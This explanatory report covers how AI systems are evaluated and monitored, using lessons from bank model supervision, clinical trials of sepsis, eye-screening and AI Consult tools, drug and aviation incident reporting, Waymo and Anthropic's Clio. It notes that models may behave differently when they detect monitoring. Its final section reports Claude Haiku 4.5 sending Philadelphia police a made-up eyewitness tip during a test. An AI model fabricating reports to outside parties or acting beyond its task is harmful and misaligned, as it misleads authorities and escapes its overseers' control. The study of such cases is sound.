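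Choong and colleagues asked financial specialists for further review but do not report the results. They also wrote a checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but have not formally tested it with specialists. No evaluation has yet shown that these scenarios reveal more problems than ones that bank staff or an AI model could write alone. The method's clearest advantage is that it records where each scenario came from, so others can repeat or criticise the work.

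Banks do not always learn whether their systems worked. For example, Choong and colleagues point out that it is hard to link a report of suspicious activity to what the police did with it. Backtesting would not help much here because the outcome is missing.

### Supervision and the crisis of 2008

Banks have supervisors with legal powers and can measure many of their mistakes in money, two advantages that many organisations using AI lack. These advantages did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008, when many models badly underestimated losses on mortgages and related investments, even though the Basel Committee had introduced its backtesting rules in 1996 and the OCC had issued guidance on validating models in 2000.

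Many of the failed models relied on data from years when house prices were rising. When prices fell across the US, many borrowers defaulted at about the same time, so modelers could not take stable conditions or independent losses for granted. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm periods. A chatbot with a good record in quiet months could likewise fail when thousands of customers have the same urgent problem.

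The 2011 guidance did not remove the temptation to change an inconvenient model. In the "London Whale" case, which became public in 2012, traders changed a value-at-risk model to make their risk look lower (Osterrieder, 2025, lecture slides). An AI company's product team would face a similar temptation if it could change the test that decides whether its product is released. Giving separate staff control of the test can reduce this problem, but those staff still depend on the company for their pay.

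Supervisors also need the willingness and authority to act on what they find. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) reported that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. But US regulators had recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the regulators to drop these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

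## Which evaluation practices from healthcare suit AI systems?

Healthcare's practice of testing a product in stages suits AI systems well because each stage can expose problems that earlier ones miss. Randomised trials are harder to borrow because they need an outcome that fits the system's use and enough patients to detect a realistic benefit. In Kenyan clinics, for example, doctors who read clinicians' notes found fewer errors among clinicians with an AI tool, but a later randomised trial could not show that patients did better.

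| Stage | What a good result can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past records | The model cannot do the task even with tidy data | It may fail on other hospitals' patients |
| External validation | The model works only where its developers built it | Live data may arrive late or incomplete |
| Silent running | The live system breaks down or floods staff with alerts | Staff may ignore or misread its output |
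| Supervised pilot | The tool obviously disrupts work or often causes harm | Patients may be no better off |
| Randomised trial | The tool makes no difference to the measured outcome | It may cause rare harms, or a new version may do worse |
| Approval of later changes | An update fails the tests agreed with the regulator | The update may cause problems those tests do not cover |

### Past records and external validation

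Developers usually test a model first on the records of past patients, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. Epic Systems, a large American hospital software company, tested a model this way that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means that the model would give a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

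External validation means testing a system on data or sites that played no part in building it. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

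The two results differ partly because they rest on different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well under that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

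A model's performance at one hospital may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the same sepsis model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems that had tuned it. It outperformed the original in all four, but the results still varied.

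| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Most alerts were false at every site because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with roughly 163 of the other 959.

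The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, and the model cannot make reliable predictions without one. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know that these cases were left out.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether either version saves lives.

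### Silent running

In a silent trial, the system processes live data but staff do not see its output. The hospital can then count alerts and find missing data before anyone's care depends on the system.

Running a model silently also keeps its alerts from affecting the measurement. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order antibiotics and a culture, which count toward the researchers' definition of sepsis. A false alarm can then look like a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts. The researchers therefore ran only the old version silently, and checked that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch.

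Silent running can be useful after launch too. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Its most serious alert is a red warning, which the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. In the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red warning only slightly less often among clinicians who could see the warnings. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often not heeding them.

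### A supervised pilot in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen with unclear ones.

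For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes what they saw. The system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in ten minutes, whereas a specialist's reading sometimes took ten weeks. But nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet caused further delays.

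An accuracy figure that covers only accepted images leaves out patients whose images the system rejects. If a system rejects 20 of 100 images and classifies 90% of the other 80 correctly, only 72 of the 100 get a correct result.

The pilot also had benefits. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said patients cared more about their experience at the clinic than about whether a person or an AI read their images.

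*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study at nine Thai sites, which analyzed data from 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* notes that image rejection remained a problem, at 8% to 39%. The study ended in March 2020, before Google's findings from the 11 clinics were widely known, so it does not test improvements made in response to them.

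Staff may be able to predict some of these problems. *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, presents a workshop in which care workers and data scientists use cards describing 11 kinds of difficulty, such as poor environmental conditions and disrupted workflows. The researchers tried it with 26 practitioners at two British organisations. Participants found it helped them see how the software and their work affected each other, but the study did not test whether the workshop prevented problems.

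### AI Consult in Penda's clinics

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients without a doctor present. Before the 2025 study, Penda audited 100 answers from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none harmful among the 99 it could assess. This is only limited reassurance, because a tool that gave harmful answers 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 99.

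For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda used the first month for training and repairs. Observers noticed that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, a problem earlier testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers then coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues.

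Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
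| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The figures in the last column imply that doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a fall of about 7 percentage points, and for that to be a 13% reduction, the starting rate must have been about 55%.

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the doctors saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

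### Choosing the comparison and the outcome

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a trial focused on patients' health. They had to decide what to compare the tool with, which outcome to measure, and whom to randomise.

The control group should get the care that patients would otherwise receive. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, that meant letting people search the web as usual. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians in the control group used the same record-keeping software with AI Consult switched off. If they had used paper, the trial would have mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of computerised records.

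Usual care at Penda was already good. Automatic reminders and other efforts had raised compliance with clinical guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues think a clinic with lower standards might gain more from the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family doctors independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which clinicians had the tool.

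Combining several events into one outcome gives researchers more cases to analyse, but a return visit for a lingering cough then counts as much as a death. Hospitalisation and death matter more to patients but are rare in primary care. A calculation for the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in their rates would require more than 100,000 patients.

### Randomising clinicians or clinics

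The simplest trial would switch AI Consult on or off at random for each patient. But clinicians would still remember what they had learned from the tool when they saw patients without it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI group initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the course of the study, a sign of such learning. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians and assigned all of each clinician's patients to the same group.

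This makes each extra patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Compared with randomising individual patients, the trial needs more of them by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The correlation ρ measures how similar one clinician's patients are in their outcomes, from 0 (no more similar than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With 20 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.05:

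1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

A trial that would otherwise need 1,000 patients now needs 1,950, or about 20 from each of 98 clinicians. Recruiting more patients per clinician is an inefficient way to make up the difference. With 90 patients per clinician, the trial needs 5,450 patients from 61 clinicians.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a factor of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. If the true correlation had been 0.05, their trial would have been far too small.

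Clinicians in the same building can also share what they learn across trial groups. Randomising whole clinics would prevent this, but it requires even more patients. The trial's 16 clinics had an average of 584 patients each. If patients of one clinic were as similar as patients of one clinician, the factor would have been about 4.3. With only eight clinics in each group, one unusual clinic could also have distorted the result.

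### Results of the Kenyan trial

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

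The adjusted result favours the tool but the raw percentages do not, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 in the control group and 1,088 in the AI group. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect where people were treated.

The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a very large benefit is unlikely. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed four to five times as many patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

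Clinicians' notes improved, as they had in the 2025 study. Experts were also more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. But the trial found no clear differences in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, so measuring the quality of notes is not a safe substitute for measuring care or health.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. This makes the trial a better guide to ordinary use but may have reduced the benefit.

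The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult until the week before, and whatever they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

None of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, appeared to result from the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. The tool may well have helped that child greatly, but one case cannot show how often it helps or misleads. The trial could easily miss such a benefit, because an undetected heart defect may cause no obvious trouble within 14 days.

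### What reporting guidelines require

Readers can learn from a trial only if they know what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends a standard checklist for reports of randomised trials to cover trials of AI systems. Under the extended checklist, researchers should state which version of the system they used, how they obtained its input data and dealt with poor-quality data, what skills its users needed, and how its output affected decisions. They should also analyse its errors and say whether others can access it.

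DECIDE-AI covers the earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Its checklist includes the users and their training, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and any changes made to the system during the study. Under this checklist, a report on the Thai clinics would have to describe the rejected photographs and the slow internet as well as the system's accuracy.

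Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. They identified the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, gave its settings and published the full instructions it received. They also disclosed that a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

Reporting guidelines for clinical trials are among the easiest healthcare practices for AI developers to adopt, since following them requires no regulator and little money. But they cover only how a trial is reported, so a trial with a poor outcome measure can still satisfy every item.

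### Approving changes in advance

Trial results apply to the version that researchers tested, so updates need checks of their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for certain updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a plan should have three parts:

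- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects, including risks

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

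Suppose a company sells an eye-screening system that works with one brand of camera. Its plan could say that the company will retrain the model for a second brand, test it on 2,000 new photographs, and release the update only if the model detects at least 90% of cases and rejects no more than 5% of images. If the update fails, the old version stays in use. The plan would not cover adding another disease, such as glaucoma. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

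The method is harder to apply when a clinic builds its tool on another company's model. Penda designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace, but a different model might give red warnings far more often. Penda also had no regulator to approve a plan, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit.

An organisation in this position can still write its own plan. Agweyu and colleagues intend to release the anonymised notes, AI responses and expert ratings from 2,000 cases. Penda could run a new model on these cases and have doctors review the warnings that differ from the current model's. It could then run the new model without showing clinicians its warnings before switching. That would catch many faults, though it would not show how clinicians respond to the new warnings.

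### Do models change too fast for trials?

The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 model, and its results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). By then, AI companies had released much more capable models. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

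But enrolling the patients took only 12 weeks. Nearly all the delay came afterwards, during follow-up, analysis, writing and peer review. Researchers could shorten that delay by preparing the analysis in advance and publishing preliminary results. Trials that look for smaller benefits would still be slow. At the same enrolment rate, recruiting enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% would take about a year.

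An adaptive trial can change while it is running, according to rules set in advance. Researchers might check the results every three months, drop a model that is clearly doing worse, and add a newer one as another group. They should compare the new model's patients with control patients from the same months, because illnesses vary with the season. They also need a stricter standard of proof, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If a tool has no effect and researchers check the results five times during the trial at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

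Adaptive trials remove the need to set up a new trial for each version of an AI system, but each version still needs its own patients. These trials are therefore more useful for finding large differences than for confirming small ones.

A trial that records how people used the tool can also remain useful after the model is obsolete, because a better model may have some of the same problems. A more accurate version of AI Consult would not help patients whose clinicians ignore it, and a better eye-screening model would still need an internet connection if it ran on a distant server.

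### Systems without a single use

A general-purpose AI system has no equivalent of a drug's indication, the condition it treats. Agweyu and colleagues faced a similar problem even within one network of clinics. The patients had everything from fevers to skin complaints, so no single-disease measure could capture the tool's value. They say it is still unclear which outcome suits such a tool best.

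The usual proposal for evaluating general-purpose models is to test one use at a time. Google's eye-screening system was easier to evaluate because it had one task and specialists could check its answers. A hospital can similarly test a general-purpose model on a specific job, such as checking prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and keep its other uses disabled until it has tested them.

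Separate uses generally need separate trials, or one trial large enough to study each use. The Kenyan trial examined malaria prescriptions, but only 59 of its patients received one. The confidence interval ran from an 83% reduction in the odds of incorrect prescribing to more than a threefold increase, which is too wide to show whether malaria prescribing improved or worsened.

Nobody can run a trial for every question that people ask a public chatbot. Developers could start with common uses where mistakes are dangerous, such as deciding whether to go to hospital. A good result would support only that use, and users could still ask the chatbot about anything else.

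## How are AI systems monitored after release, and how are incidents reported?

Companies monitor released AI systems mainly by analysing usage records, collecting complaints and investigating incidents. They need to do this because even thousands of successful tests cannot rule out a failure that is rare in any single use but happens often across millions of users. Medicine and aviation have long-established systems for collecting reports of harm and near misses. AI has several incident databases but nothing as well organised, and some of Europe's main reporting duties do not yet apply in practice.

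### Why clean tests miss rare failures

Suppose a chatbot passes *n* independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
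|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. The calculation also makes assumptions that favor the developer. If the 3,000 tests are 300 questions worded ten ways each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests. If real users ask about things the testers never thought of, the bound does not apply to those questions.

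Auditors who read a random sample of conversations after release face the same limit. Monitoring therefore needs ways to find the failures, such as user complaints or an automated search of every conversation.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of how organisations monitor AI. The researchers worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted excerpts from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. The table applies these categories to a chatbot that answers voters' questions.

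| Category | Possible measure for a voting chatbot | An obstacle that practitioners or researchers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of polling places it gets right this week | Correct answers to check against are late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Response times on election day | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether voters check its answers | Companies know little about who their users are or what they intend |
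| Security | Attempts to make it write false notices | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether it follows local rules on personal data | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its mistakes fall mostly on one group of voters | Few organisations have measures of people's well-being |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected how people interact with released systems.

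One functionality problem is drift, where a system's results change over time. Drift is hard to interpret because the users may have changed instead of the model. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 10% of hard ones. If hard questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total, its overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind. Companies can avoid mistaking this for a decline in the model by tracking the error rate for each kind of question separately.

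In every category, organisations lack trusted standards for what to measure, and nobody seems to have a complete view of a system. A model's developer may not know how people use products that other companies build on it, and those companies may not know how the model works. Monitoring is also harder when employees use personal accounts to ask AI tools work questions.

Monitoring also costs money, and organisations have weak incentives to publish what they find. Workshop participants mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Even willing organisations can move slowly; one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

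These findings describe the obstacles that concerned the people NIST invited, but they do not measure how common each one is or test any solution. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists practical questions that remain open, including how often to monitor, how to reduce the burden on users, and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks.

### How medicine collects reports of side effects

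A drug trial with 3,000 patients can miss rare reactions, just as 3,000 tests of a chatbot can miss rare failures, so regulators continue to collect reports after a drug goes on sale. In the US, drug manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A report does not have to prove that the drug caused the problem, because the FDA uses these reports to identify suspected harms that should be investigated.

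Most side effects never reach such databases. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. A doctor may not connect a symptom with a drug, may consider the reaction too well known to report, or may not have time to fill in the form.

The databases also cannot show how many people took a drug without trouble. Analysts therefore often compare reports with other reports. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, could be used for chatbots too. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, of which 30 concern wrong drug doses, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 60 do:

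(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.03 = 5

If wrong doses make up five times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A as of those about other chatbots, that is a good reason to examine its answers about medicines, but it does not mean that chatbot A gets doses wrong five times as often. Perhaps more nurses use it, or a news story prompted people to report that mistake. The ratio would also rise if chatbot A improved at everything except doses, because people would report fewer of its other mistakes.

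### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a national system for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the person who sent a report before removing the details that identify them. They send out alerts about urgent dangers and add the anonymous reports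 to a public database.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns about the violation in another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI has no close equivalent to the near-miss reporting systems used in safety-critical fields. An engineer who notices a near miss usually has to report it to an employer, which has reasons to keep it private. A user has less to lose but may not know where to report, or even that something went wrong. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. A good reporting system would probably need a short form, a recipient other than the company's management, and a visible response to reports. Protection from punishment matters most for staff, because users rarely face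 it.

### Why incident counts mislead

A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, meaning how much people used the system. Suppose chatbot A has 40 reported incidents in 100 million conversations and chatbot B has ten in 5 million:

chatbot A: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 incidents per million conversations

chatbot B: 10 ÷ 5 = 2 incidents per million conversations

Chatbot A has four times as many reported incidents as the other chatbot, but only a fifth of the incident rate. The rates are comparable only if the two chatbots have similar users and their incidents are similarly likely to be reported. If one company makes reporting easier, its chatbot will look worse even when incidents are no more common.

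Public complaints have the same limitation. For *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots from Reddit. They used an AI model to sort the complaints into NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and privacy. The model correctly categorized 87% of a checked sample of 200. The most frequent complaints were about whether a chatbot worked properly. Users associated safety and fairness problems more with GPT, privacy problems more with Gemini, and security problems more with Claude.

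These differences are useful for deciding what to investigate. But they can't be used to calculate how often Gemini violates a user's privacy, because they reflect what people chose to discuss, and the researchers collected only top-ranking posts.

### AI incident databases

Three public databases that Rao and colleagues mention collect AI incidents in different ways.

| Database | Where its cases come from | Best use |
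|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, often news articles, and editors group those about the same event | Learning what happened in a particular case |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software finds and sorts news articles from many countries | Following what the press covers over time |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AI model classifies cases from the AI Incident Database | Looking up cases by type of risk or severity |

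Adding the three databases' totals would count many events more than once, because the MIT tracker reuses another database's cases and all three rely heavily on press reports. Each database also uses its own criteria, according to a comparison that Rao and colleagues cite. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes incidents that harmed someone from hazards that could plausibly have done so.

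The three databases depend on the press, so they favour incidents that are dramatic or involve famous companies. All three may include a chatbot that gives a politician an absurd answer but miss one that sends 500 voters to the wrong polling place. Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one person to notice. If a hiring tool slightly lowers the scores of thousands of older applicants, someone would have to compare outcomes across the whole group to find the harm.

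The databases are still valuable as collections of examples. A hospital planning to buy a note-taking tool can read about what has gone wrong elsewhere and add those situations to its own tests. As with reports of software flaws, a case is more useful if it includes the exact version of the system, which news articles often leave out.

### Waymo's crash rate and the freeway closures

Driverless cars are unusual among AI systems because the company operating them knows exactly how far they have driven. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

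Waymo's cars nevertheless kept failing when a road was closed or police were holding back traffic. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

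The crash figures can be accurate and the regulator's concern justified. According to Waymo, the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count toward its crash rate. The rate is also an average over every kind of driving. If a fleet met an active freeway closure once in every 100,000 miles, it would meet only 2,700 of them in 270 million miles, and could handle them badly without much effect on the average. Waymo also drove many of its 270 million miles before November 2025, when it began offering freeway trips to passengers in California.

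MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from the total because Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. He also said that remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble. The crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and the staff, and could change if the company added cars faster than staff.

Even 270 million miles is too few to settle every question about rare harm. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths in 270 million miles could still have a true death rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million, which is close to the national average. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is stronger.

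The regulator treated near misses as a reason to act before anyone was hurt, as aviation does. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective actions, and freeway rides returned gradually from late July. When cars kept entering construction zones, the regulator could conclude that the corrections were insufficient. The new restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards. If the cars handled 300 varied closures without a failure, that would support a failure rate below one in 100, which may still be too high for a car approaching road workers at speed.

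### What usage records can and cannot show

Most chatbot failures happen in private, whereas other drivers and the police can see a car in a closed lane. The company's own records are often the only evidence of these failures, and reading them can expose users' illnesses, debts or family quarrels.

Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, analyses conversations without requiring staff to read them. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a further automated check removes descriptions that could identify someone. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes, so they might learn, for example, that many people ask for help replying to a landlord.

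This is a good way to discover unplanned uses. A company whose chatbot was meant for office work might find that thousands of people ask it about medication, and could then test how well it answers those questions. Evaluators could also use the groups to make their test questions resemble real ones.

Clio's privacy protections make rare harms harder to find. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 20,000 conversations, or 50 in a million. If analysts can see only groups of at least 200 conversations, a group of those 50 would never appear. The 50 would probably be scattered among ordinary conversations about medicines anyway, because Clio groups conversations by subject, not by whether the answer was right. Lowering the minimum to 20 would show more detail but make it easier to recognise a person with an unusual illness. Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, call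 this a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

They also acknowledge other limits, which Rao and colleagues list in their review. Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended. A request for the symptoms of poisoning could come from a worried parent, a novelist or a poisoner. Patterns among Claude's users may not hold for another company's product, and conversations do not show the full effects of AI on society.

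Conversations are also a poor record of what happens next. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital, the conversation may end there whether the person went, stayed at home or died. A student who stops writing to an AI tutor may have understood the lesson or given up. To learn what happened, a company would have to follow up with people after the conversation, as researchers did when they phoned patients in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. It could ask a random sample of consenting users two weeks later what they had done with the advice. Some would not reply, and people harmed by the advice might be among the hardest to reach.

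### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a police site that asks for information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the form as though it might have some. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the message as a made-up eyewitness account.

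Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. By then, it had gone unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

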